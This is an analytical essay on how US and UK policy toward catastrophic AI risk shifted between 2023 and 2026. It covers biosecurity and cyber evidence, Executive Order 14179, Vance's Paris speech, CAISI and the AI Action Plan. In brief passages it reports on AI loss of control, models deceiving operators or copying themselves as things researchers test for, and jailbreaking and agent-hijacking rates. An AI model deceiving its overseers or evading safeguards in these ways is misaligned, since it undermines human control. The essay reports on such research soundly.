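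Governments had good access to this work. The report came out on 29 January 2025, six days after Trump signed Executive Order 14179, but OpenAI had been publishing results for o1 since September. The report's advisory panel also included an official from the US Department of Commerce. Peter Kyle and his French counterpart, Clara Chappaz, wrote in a joint foreword that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety".

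### The evidence dilemma

The January report also called the difficulty officials faced the "evidence dilemma". They could act on limited evidence, with measures that might prove ineffective or unnecessary, or wait for stronger evidence, when it might be too late to prepare.

The dilemma arises because models change faster than researchers can study them. OpenAI published its GPT-4 trial ten months after it released the model, and o1 made the result out of date less than eight months later. Biological weapons research faces further obstacles. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second full edition, researchers who test AI on weapons work risk breaking national security laws or treaties, so they often use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments also classify much of what they know about real attackers.

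The experts described two kinds of rule that might ease the problem. One would require a precaution only when tests reveal an agreed warning sign. The other would require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. The difference matters most when the results are unclear, because developers could then release the model under the first rule but not under the second.

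The dilemma does not settle which mistake is worse, since that depends on what a government thinks a precaution costs.

### New measurements and new safeguards, spring and summer 2025

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, has 322 questions, many with images, about practical problems in virus laboratories. People learn how to solve these problems mostly through laboratory work, and sceptics had argued that a chatbot could not supply that knowledge. Virologists with internet access averaged 22 percent on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44 percent and did better than 94 percent of the virologists it was compared with.

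The result weakened one reassuring argument, that models have textbook knowledge but not practical laboratory knowledge. It did not weaken another, which is that answering a question about a failed experiment is easier than running the experiment, and a novice may not know what to ask.

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, published a more general measure in March 2025. Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. They then estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete half the time. For the best model at the time, this was just under an hour. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the first of two short updates, that this length rose from 18 minutes to more than two hours over the year to October.

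The length of task that models could complete grew from 18 minutes to at least 120 in twelve months, a factor of at least 6.7, or about 2.7 doublings. It had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019, and at that rate 18 minutes would have grown to only about an hour. Task length matters because a serious cyberattack involves many steps in sequence, as would any escape from human control, and models had tended to go wrong partway through long tasks. It does not measure danger directly.

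On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections than it had used before. These guard against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but applied them because it could not rule out that further testing would show it was.

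OpenAI said much the same a few weeks later. Fortune (2025) reported on 19 June that the company expected some successors of o3 to reach the high-risk level for biological weapons in its safety policy, and that it was most concerned about users with little scientific training. OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it did not think it acceptable to wait for a biological threat event before deciding how strong safeguards should be. On 17 July it released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security nonprofit, explains that OpenAI classed the agent as having "High capability" in biology because it might meaningfully help novices. The company admitted that it had no definitive evidence of this. Google DeepMind took a similar step in August, too late to affect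 the American plan of 23 July.

The companies that made these decisions wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results, and they had the same commercial interest that British officials had noted in 2023. But safeguards cost money and block some requests from legitimate scientists, so adopting them is better evidence of real concern than issuing a public warning, which costs almost nothing.

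A developer may say it "could not rule out" a danger because the model has improved, or because the tests have become too easy to distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. Both seem to have happened in 2025. Models were matching experts on many of the written tests, and few people had run the slower trials that would have settled the matter. The decisions therefore show that an argument for the models' safety had failed, but they don't show that novices could now build weapons.

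### The updates of late 2025 and the 2026 report

Later findings could not have influenced a decision in July 2025, but they help show whether the earlier alarm was temporary. In their October update, Bengio and colleagues still described the evidence on biological weapons as limited and contested, but they were firmer about cyberattacks. In DARPA's competition, one AI system had found 77 percent of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and repaired 61 percent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considered it almost certain that AI would make attacks more effective by 2027.

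In November, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' second update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* reported that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were less than a year behind the best closed models. If a closed model needed special protections in May 2025, an open-weight model of similar ability could be expected by mid-2026, and users could remove its protections.

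Bengio and colleagues published the second full report in February 2026. It listed no American nominee and covered evidence up to December 2025. The new evidence on uplift included a trial that Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4, in which a model without the relevant safeguards helped substantially more than the internet alone with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier trials had found small effects or none, but the experts noted that those trials had small and possibly unrepresentative samples and had quickly gone out of date as models improved. They called the evidence mixed and wanted larger studies to confirm the newer findings.

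The experts now had evidence of AI-assisted cyberattacks from outside the laboratory. Criminals and state-backed groups were using AI, and in November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had automated 80 to 90 percent of the work of an intrusion. Nobody had reported an attack that AI carried out from start to finish, and the experts could not say whether AI had made attacks more frequent or more severe overall. On loss of control, researchers had seen early forms of worrying behaviour in laboratory tests, but existing models did not show it consistently and could not operate alone for long enough to pose the risk.

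As of late 2026, the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has drawn particular attention to what AI can do in cybersecurity. No later measurement suggests that those of early 2025 overstated where AI abilities were heading.

### The case for lower concern

Sceptics could point to several predictions that had gone wrong. Many people had feared that AI fakes would distort the elections of 2024, when countries with about half the world's population voted. The fakes appeared but seem to have changed little. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half were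 not intended to deceive. The interim report had given a reason to expect little effect, which was that people running disinformation campaigns may find it harder to spread false content than to make it.

Fears about elections did not come true, but this is little direct evidence about pathogens, because the two harms have different bottlenecks. It does affect how far to trust people who issued both warnings. The Bletchley signatories had mentioned disinformation as a risk that AI might amplify, but their clause on catastrophe concerned other dangers.

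There was also no sudden takeoff, a period in which AI speeds up its own development so much that its abilities jump within months or even weeks. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, later emphasized this absence. How much two years without a takeoff should count depends on what someone had predicted. A person who gave a takeoff a 5 percent chance each year should have expected two years without one about 90 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so they learned almost nothing. A person who gave it a 50 percent chance each year should have expected that outcome only a quarter of the time and ought to have revised their view considerably. Most official statements of 2023, including Sunak's speech, were closer to the lower forecast.

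Test scores also overstated progress in practice. Bengio and colleagues reported that the best AI agents completed only 30 percent of 175 office tasks in a simulated software firm, and that the best model succeeded at 12 percent of open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip. In one controlled study, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used AI tools. Jobs and wages had barely changed overall by mid-2025, though the test scores alone would have suggested much more disruption. High scores in virology might likewise not translate into a working weapon.

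Kapoor and Narayanan made this case most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy because businesses and institutions had to reorganise around them. They expected AI to spread slowly for the same reason, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and thought that ordinary methods such as auditing and monitoring could keep it under control. They accepted that people would misuse AI, but recommended making society more resilient, for example by improving defences against cyberattacks, instead of trying to restrict access to powerful models. Both had worked on the January 2025 report, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser, so sceptics also contributed to the official review.

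The argument is strongest against forecasts of rapid economic change and of a single system escaping human control. It is weaker on weapons, because slow adoption across the economy does not protect people from a small group that adopts a tool quickly. Attackers can move quickly because they don't need the kind of approval that can take years for an AI product in a hospital.

Surveys supported neither side decisively. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about the long-term effects of AI. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, but the median answer to the main question was 5 percent, and most respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76 percent of 475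 respondents thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AI with human-level general abilities. These results cannot establish how likely a catastrophe is, but they show that by early 2025 experts as a group had neither accepted nor rejected the fears of 2023.

Another weakness in the case for alarm was that AI companies had produced much of the evidence on biological weapons. Bengio's teams marked such work with an asterisk in their reference lists. Some of the studies had been neither peer reviewed nor replicated by other researchers. A cautious reader could reasonably discount these findings, but the UK institute, which does not sell AI models, had found the same trend, as Kyle acknowledged in his letter of February 2025.

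### How far a neutral reader should have moved

The table shows whether the published evidence for catastrophic risk at each date was stronger or weaker than at the time of the Bletchley summit. It does not show the size of the risk, which nobody had measured.

| Danger | January 2025 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Somewhat more concerned, after o1 | As in January, with the full report now public | Clearly more concerned |
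| Cyberattacks | Slightly more concerned | As in January | Somewhat more concerned |
| Loss of control | Little changed | Little changed | Slightly more concerned, and still very unsure |

The January entry for biological weapons reflects two changes in the evidence. The trials of early 2024 justified slightly less concern, and o1 then justified a larger increase in concern because it reached a level that GPT-4 had not. Someone who relied on the interim report and missed the autumn results would have made an honest mistake. By 29 January, that excuse was hard to sustain, at least for governments that had nominated experts to the panel.

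Between the American order of 23 January and the British renaming of 14 February, little new evidence appeared on any of the three dangers, and none of it gave a scientific reason to worry less. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a cheap model that reasons in steps as o1 does, which suggested that such abilities would spread more quickly. If anything, this should have made a neutral reader more concerned about misuse.

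By July, the case on biological weapons rested on several kinds of evidence, each flawed in a different way: the virology scores, Anthropic's trial and the precautions that two leading companies had taken. The strongest real-world evidence on cyberattacks had not yet appeared. On loss of control, models were completing longer tasks, which partly weakened the reassurance that they could not keep working for long, but it was still almost as unclear as before whether they would ever turn against their operators.

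Given the evidence available in July 2025, a government could reasonably have stopped worrying about election deepfakes or a takeoff within months, but it had no comparable reason to worry less about biological weapons or cyberattacks than it did at the time of the Bletchley summit.

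## What reasons did the new US administration give for dropping the language of safety?

Trump and his officials said they were abandoning Biden's AI policy mainly because it burdened companies and imposed left-wing ideas on them. In the main official texts of early 2025, they did not dispute any finding about biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Trump first promised to cancel Executive Order 14110 in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit and before most of the relevant evidence existed.

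The Biden administration had begun to treat testing AI models as national security work before it left office, so the new administration's break with it was less complete than the change in wording suggests.

### Biden's turn towards security

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. He wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the technology faster, and warned that the country risked losing ground to strategic competitors if it moved too slowly. He also made the US institute the government's main point of contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. The institute had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. Testers would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons, and whether they could carry out malicious acts on their own.

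On 20 November, after Trump had won the election, the institute set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, with members from agencies including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security.

OpenAI had released an early version of o1 in September, but the memorandum is poor evidence that the government was responding to an alarming result. Biden had ordered officials to draft it a year earlier, in Executive Order 14110, and had given them 270 days. The taskforce had no such deadline. It may have been a response to better models, or outgoing officials may have wanted to give the institute a job that Republicans would value.

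Biden's government was therefore already talking about competitors and security before the election, but it still used the word "safety". In November 2024, Lovelace (2024) reported in The Washington Times that concerns about safety and potential abuses were "front and center" in Biden's AI policy.

### From a rally in Iowa to the Oval Office

Trump made his promise at a campaign rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on 2 December 2023, 33 days after Biden signed the order (Barton 2023, *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids*). The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* reports that he promised to cancel the order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans "on day one". He also claimed that Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's homeland security secretary, had used AI to censor political speech.

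The Republican Party (2024) promised to repeal Biden's order in the election platform it adopted on 8 July 2024. In two sentences on AI, Republicans called the order "dangerous" because it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, and said they supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". They mentioned no danger from AI itself. TIME reported that the promise worried some AI experts, but few voters seem to have been thinking about it. Fortune (2024) noted that month that AI was not yet a top concern for the American public. Trump's victory is therefore weak evidence that voters wanted the change in AI policy that his party had already chosen.

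Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 of Biden's actions to be revoked. Trump justified the list as a whole by criticising diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and gave no reason specific to AI.

In the same document, Trump told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memorandums and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. The review covered the October memorandum on AI but did not single it out. Trump also had a legal matter to settle, because Biden's AI order had amended a 2015 order declaring a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. In March he informed the Speaker of the House that the emergency remained in effect, so the government still officially regarded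 cyberattacks as a serious threat after he had cancelled Biden's AI policy.

Executive Order 14179 followed on 23 January. The first full International AI Safety Report, by Bengio's team, came out six days later. By then, Trump had revoked the old policy, set a new goal and ordered a plan for reaching it.

### The reasons in Executive Order 14179

In *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order that fills less than two pages of the Federal Register, Trump wrote that existing policies acted as barriers to innovation and that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The words "risk" and "China" do not appear in the order, and "safe" appears only in the title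 of Biden's earlier order.

Fortune (2025) reported that Trump ordered officials to identify the policies that stood in the way, without naming any himself. They were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any action that was, or might be, inconsistent with American dominance or an obstacle to it. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and grant exemptions until they could do so. Officials had 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's own use and purchase of AI, and 180 days to write an action plan.

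Presidents seldom cite studies in executive orders, so Trump's failure to mention research is weaker evidence of his priorities than his instructions for this review. He asked officials whether each measure obstructed American dominance, but not whether it had reduced any danger or what the government would stop learning without it. Under those instructions, officials could conclude that a weapons test was a burden, but had no reason to consider whether its benefits justified that burden.

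Trump's officials came closest to making a claim about the danger in the fact sheet issued with the order, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025). They described Biden's requirements for companies as "unnecessarily burdensome" and his control over AI development as "onerous and unnecessary". They did not say whether they meant that the danger was small, that the precautions did not work or that something else already dealt with the problem. They also said that Trump was "fulfilling his promise".

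The complaint about ideology had a real basis. Biden had told agencies to deal with discrimination by algorithms, and Defense One (2024) reported that his order had already led to a final rule on nondiscrimination in health programmes that use AI. A conservative could object to such rules on principle, but that does not explain why Trump also cancelled the duty to report dangerous capabilities, which had nothing to do with diversity. He could have revoked only the provisions on discrimination, but revoking the whole order was quicker and he had promised to do it.

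The order, the fact sheet and the platform's passage on AI do not mention China, though some supporters of the order did. Rebecca Grant, in *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China*, published by the Lexington Institute, an American defence think tank, presented the revocation as part of a contest with Beijing. Officials may have seen it the same way, since "dominance" implies a rival, but they did not include this among the reasons they published that week.

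### Vance in Paris

JD Vance gave a fuller account of the administration's thinking on 11 February, in his speech to the Paris summit, where the United States was absent from the list of signatories, PBS News reported. The transcript is in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He made four main points:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and other countries should choose the United States as their partner.
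- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI must remain free from ideological bias, and the United States would not let American AI become a tool for censorship.
- AI would create jobs and make workers more productive.

Vance treated safety mostly as a distraction or a pretext. He said that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but would depend on building power plants and chip factories. He also said that the companies demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those that already led the market. When such a company asked for safety rules, he said, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

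On ideology, he complained about AI image generators that showed George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He was apparently referring to Google's Gemini, which had produced similar pictures a year earlier. This is an odd argument against Biden's order, which did not require Google to design Gemini that way.

Vance did accept that AI could be dangerous in the wrong hands. He said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance, and that the administration would stop adversaries from attaining "AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". He also warned against cheap technology subsidised by such regimes, from security cameras to 5G equipment, naming no country but plainly describing China. Governments at Bletchley had worried about misuse by anyone and about systems that nobody could control.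 Vance saw the threat as coming from hostile states, so the natural remedy was to stay ahead of them and protect American technology from theft.

He also predicted, without offering evidence, that AI would "never replace human beings". He did not engage with the findings of the International AI Safety Report, which had come out 13 days earlier.

In an approving opinion piece, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, Wesley Hodges (2025) highlighted Vance's concession that his emphasis on opportunity did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window". Hodges took the speech as an attack on excessive caution. The think tank R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* was also approving, and described the speech as a rejection of the precautionary principle in favour of "permissionless innovation". The precautionary principle requires a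 developer facing a serious but uncertain danger to show that a product is acceptably safe, whereas permissionless innovation lets the developer go ahead unless someone else shows that the product is harmful.

If R Street was right, Vance was answering the evidence dilemma with a rule about who bears the burden of proof. That position is respectable, but a person can hold it without having looked at the evidence.

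### The new wording at NIST

In March 2025 the new language reached scientists outside the government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US institute's parent agency, ran a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits that worked with the institute under research agreements. WIRED obtained details of a revised agreement, and its report is reprinted in EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*. NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and added a request to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", wording close to that of Trump's order.

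NIST had also removed references to tools for tracing the origin of content and labelling synthetic content. It asked one working group to develop tests that would expand "America's global AI position".

The deletion applied to a list of skills, so it did not forbid members to study safety, and WIRED said it was unclear whether the new wording would change most researchers' work. NIST's first invitation to organisations to join listed "responsible AI" among the areas of expertise, which confirms part of WIRED's account. Emma Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, a commentary for the legal news service MLex, also found in April that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach NIST's scientists and their partners. Genevieve Smith's *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (2025) described the same deletions but relied on WIRED,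 so it does not independently confirm them.

It is less clear who ordered the change. Stella Biderman, who ran a nonprofit in the consortium, told WIRED that it came "pretty much" straight from the White House, and that she was not surprised NIST had to rewrite its plan "to continue to exist". WIRED could not establish whether anyone at the White House had taken part. The government had recently dismissed dozens of NIST's employees, so officials could have cut the word "safety" to protect the work rather than on orders, and the document does not show which.

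Some of the work did stop, at least for a time. In May 2026 NIST announced that it was restarting the consortium's group on chemical and biological security. FedScoop reported that the same reorganisation removed "Safety" from the consortium's name. Officials could evidently revive research on a catastrophic danger without returning to the language of 2023.

### The administration's best case

The administration's policy had better arguments behind it than those in its orders. One was legal, and people could accept it even if they believed every warning about AI. American law already prohibited biological weapons and computer break-ins, whatever tools the offender used, and agencies could already pursue fraud and unlawful discrimination. Congress had passed no law setting out general duties for AI developers, and Biden had stretched a 1950 statute on defence production to create some. Adam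 Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, said in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree".

Existing law is strongest once a crime has an identifiable offender. It does much less to help the government learn, before a company releases a model, what the model would help a criminal do. Biden's reporting duty was meant to provide that information. Thierer's objection supports asking Congress for a better law, but Trump revoked the duty without proposing such a law.

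Economists have long made Vance's argument about incumbents. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance departments, so a rule that costs every company the same amount hurts small competitors most. Vance made the argument before he took office, saying in July 2024 that AI regulations would make it "actually harder for new entrants" (Improve the News, 2024). His suspicion of companies that ask for regulation resembles British officials' doubts in 2023 about the industry's motives.

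It fits Biden's main reporting rule badly, however. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose that a leading AI chip of the time performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and cost $2 an hour to rent. Reaching the threshold would take

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours,

at a cost of roughly $140 million for a single training run. The "grad students" and start-ups that Vance said he wanted to protect did not have that kind of money. The threshold could have started to catch smaller companies as chips became cheaper, and the Commerce Department had the power to change it, so the worry was reasonable as a forecast. It was a poor description of whom the rule burdened in January 2025.

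The remaining argument was that the fears of 2023 had not come true. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made it most directly on 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, when he wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong." He said the people he called doomers had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and rapidly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the best models performed about equally well and were becoming more specialised. Companies also kept overtaking one another, which he thought should be impossible if one of them had achieved a rapid takeoff. He acknowledged that things could change.

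Unlike the arguments in the January orders, this one rests on evidence, and Sacks had a point about the theory he described. When several companies have similar models, one system or firm is less likely to gain control over everyone else. But if five companies can build a model with expert knowledge of viruses, the public depends on all five having adequate safeguards against misuse, and the weakest safeguards may matter most. Sacks did not show that the fears about weapons had proved wrong, and the precautions Anthropic and OpenAI had taken in the preceding months suggested otherwise.

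His post also came too late to explain the decision. He published it 198 days after Trump signed Executive Order 14179 and 17 days after the White House released its action plan. Officials may have held the same view privately in January, but they could not have based it on GPT-5 or that summer's competition.

### Whether a promise can answer later evidence

When Trump made his promise in Cedar Rapids, RAND and OpenAI had not yet published their trials of biological uplift, Bengio's team had not written its interim report, and o1 was nine months away, so he cannot have been responding to any of them.

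As a candidate, Trump objected to Biden's regulation of AI on the grounds of censorship. He could fairly have argued instead that the evidence in 2023 was thin and that Biden was regulating a danger nobody had measured.

He still chose to keep his promise, and could have reconsidered in January 2025. The table pairs each policy statement with the newest public evidence on misuse.

| Date | Statement of the policy | Newest public evidence | How it had moved |
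|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2023 | Promise at the Iowa rally | British officials' paper for the Bletchley summit | Little yet measured |
| 8 July 2024 | Republican platform | Uplift trials and the interim report | Towards less concern |
| 20–23 January 2025 | Revocation and Executive Order 14179 | OpenAI's results for o1 | Towards more concern |
| 11 February 2025 | Vance's speech | The first full international report | Little change since January |

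The evidence shifted in both directions over fourteen months, but the policy did not change. In July 2024 Republicans could have cited the uplift trials in support of their position, and did not. This suggests that they were making policy on other grounds more than selecting evidence to suit it.

The revocation is a sign that Trump found the evidence reassuring only if he was more likely to revoke the order when the evidence looked reassuring than when it looked alarming. For a president guided mainly by the evidence, those chances might be 95 percent and 30 percent, a ratio of about 3.2, and a revocation would be a fair sign that he had found the evidence reassuring. For a president committed in advance, both might be 95 percent, a ratio of 1, and an observer could not tell from the revocation what he made of the evidence. The experts whom Lovelace consulted in November 2024 expected Trump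 to keep his word, and their expectation did not depend on how the next model performed.

In the administration's defence, Trump's advisers may have accepted the new evidence and still thought regulation too costly, and the published texts don't rule that out. But in that case they disagreed with Biden's advisers about the costs of regulation and the role of government, and their view prevailed because Trump won the 2024 election, not because of anything researchers had learned about AI.

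## How much concern with catastrophic risk survived in the US AI Action Plan?

The Trump administration kept most of the federal work on AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, and later expanded parts of it. Its policy on weapons therefore differed less from Biden's than its language suggested. But it paid less attention to loss of control, and it did not restore the duty on companies to report their safety tests, which left the government with less power than it had under Biden to find out what companies had built.

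### The renaming of the US institute

On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration meant to keep "safety" in the institute's name. An early draft of the announcement left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged, including its work with other countries. Five days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) instead. If Axios' two sources were right, officials dropped the word very late and did not need to redesign the organisation to do it.

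Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The charge was odd because the institute could not regulate anyone and tested models only when developers agreed. In the same statement, the Commerce Department made national security CAISI's main business. CAISI would sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that might threaten the country. It would also compare American and foreign models, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

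Lutnick's department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This probably meant dangers that testers can measure rather than harms that had already happened, since by June 2025 nobody had shown that AI had helped a novice make a pathogen. Loss of control partly meets that standard, because researchers can test whether a model deceives its operators or copies itself to another computer. Biden's memorandum of October 2024 had asked the institute to check whether models could carry out malicious acts on their own. The words "such as" still allowed tests like these, but the department no longer named them as a priority. It did tell CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems.

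### The plan as a whole

The White House published its action plan on 23 July 2025, with three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure (mainly data centres, chip factories and power), and leadership in international diplomacy and security. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, signed the introduction with David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who signed as national security adviser. After passages on the AI race and deregulation, they wrote that the government must stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing advanced technology and "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". That phrase is the closest the introduction comes to the worry at Bletchley about abilities that nobody yet understood. The words "catastrophic" and "existential" do not appear in the plan, and "safety" appears only in "safety-critical".

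Of the plan's 103 recommendations, ten (just under 10 percent) are in the three sections closest to catastrophic risk: four on testing frontier models for national-security risks, three on biosecurity, and three on interpretability, control and robustness. One of the ten is a word-for-word repeat. Including the sections on AI evaluation in general, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure and the response to AI failures brings the total to 21, or about a fifth. These counts give a rough idea of how much attention the subject received, but they are a poor guide to money or effort, because one recommendation may call for a twice-yearly meeting and another for a national research programme.

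The plan's 30 footnotes cite laws, presidential orders, agency documents and Vance's Paris speech, but no study of weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Officials may well have known the research, since they described some of the dangers accurately, but they did not present that research as a reason for the policy.

Officials were blunter about the parts of Biden's policy they disliked. They told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from 2023, to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The government was to buy language models only from developers whose systems were "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and CAISI was to examine whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points. Officials still treated bias as a problem, but they now used the word to mean political slant,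 while Biden had mostly used it to mean discrimination.

None of these deletions concerned weapons or control of AI. Officials could have defended the deletion on misinformation by citing the 2024 elections, in which AI fakes seem to have changed little, but they put it under a heading about free speech.

### The passages on weapons and control

The plan's section on frontier models opens by warning that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". It lists cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Biden's Executive Order 14110 had listed the same dangers, except for explosives. The tentative "may" also matches the Bletchley text, so officials were willing to prepare for harms not yet proven.

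However, officials gave a new reason for testing American models. Because the United States led in AI, they argued, dangers found in its models were "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries would soon possess. CAISI was to run the tests "in partnership with frontier AI developers". Officials proposed no penalty for a company that declined to take part and no rule about what should happen if a model proved dangerous.

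The AI Action Plan relied more on compulsion for biosecurity. It said that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". Laboratories can order DNA from commercial suppliers, some of which check orders for dangerous sequences and verify customers' identities. The plan recommended that every institution receiving federal research money be required to use suppliers with robust checks, and that the government enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also proposed that suppliers share data, which would make it harder for a customer rejected by one company to buy from another.

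Screening could stop an attacker even if an AI model had already given them good instructions, and it fits Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on society's defences. But the requirement would apply to federally funded customers. An attacker with private money could still look for a supplier that did not screen, unless the rule led the whole industry to do so.

The plan depends heavily on such defences because it also encourages open-weight models, which neither the company nor the government can recall once people have downloaded the weights. Officials valued these models for research and for spreading American technology abroad, and left the decision to release one "fundamentally up to the developer". They did not discuss what should happen if a developer wanted to release a model that had performed alarmingly in a weapons test.

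The AI Action Plan acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that experts often could not explain a model's output. It proposed a research programme, led by DARPA in collaboration with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, on three subjects that researchers who fear loss of control want studied. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, control covers methods of keeping a system within limits even if it misbehaves, and adversarial robustness is resistance to deliberate attempts to make a system fail.

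Officials gave a different reason for wanting these breakthroughs. They said that unpredictability makes it hard to use AI in defence and other settings "where lives are at stake", and that solving this would let the government use it more fully. The research could also help keep AI under control, since a method that reveals why a targeting system made a mistake might also reveal that a model was deceiving its operators. But the motive matters, because a programme meant to make military AI dependable might end once commanders trusted the system, before anyone had established whether more capable models would stay under control.

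### What CAISI did next

CAISI's best-known work after the plan was a series of evaluations of Chinese models. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* describes a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmark tests. The American models did better on nearly all of them, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. It was much easier to trick AI agents using DeepSeek's models into following an attacker's instructions (hijacking) and to get round the models' safeguards (jailbreaking). DeepSeek's models also repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones.

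That evaluation combined security testing with assessments of commercial competition and ideology, as the plan had asked. CAISI's study of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did the same. According to NIST, the model still trailed leading American systems in cyber tasks but improved on earlier open-weight models. CAISI also measured how heavily the model censored its answers in different languages and how often people had downloaded it. Censorship and downloads matter for competition with China, but they are little help in judging whether a model could help cause a catastrophe.

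Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models overall. This supports the plan's argument that American models offer a preview of what foreign models will later be able to do. If the same gap applied to biology, a dangerous ability found in an American model in January could be available in a downloadable Chinese model by September. The eight months is an average over many kinds of task, so the gap for any single danger could be longer or shorter.

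CAISI also continued to work with Britain. In July 2026 the two countries' institutes jointly tested the cyber abilities of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) reports that Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. If the tests had found dangerous abilities, defenders would have had only days to prepare before the weights came out.

At home, the centre had been working on security with two developers, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that three more companies signed agreements on 5 May 2026. Biden's officials had created an interagency taskforce in November 2024 to test AI for national-security risks, including nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber threats. It also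 grew, and more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

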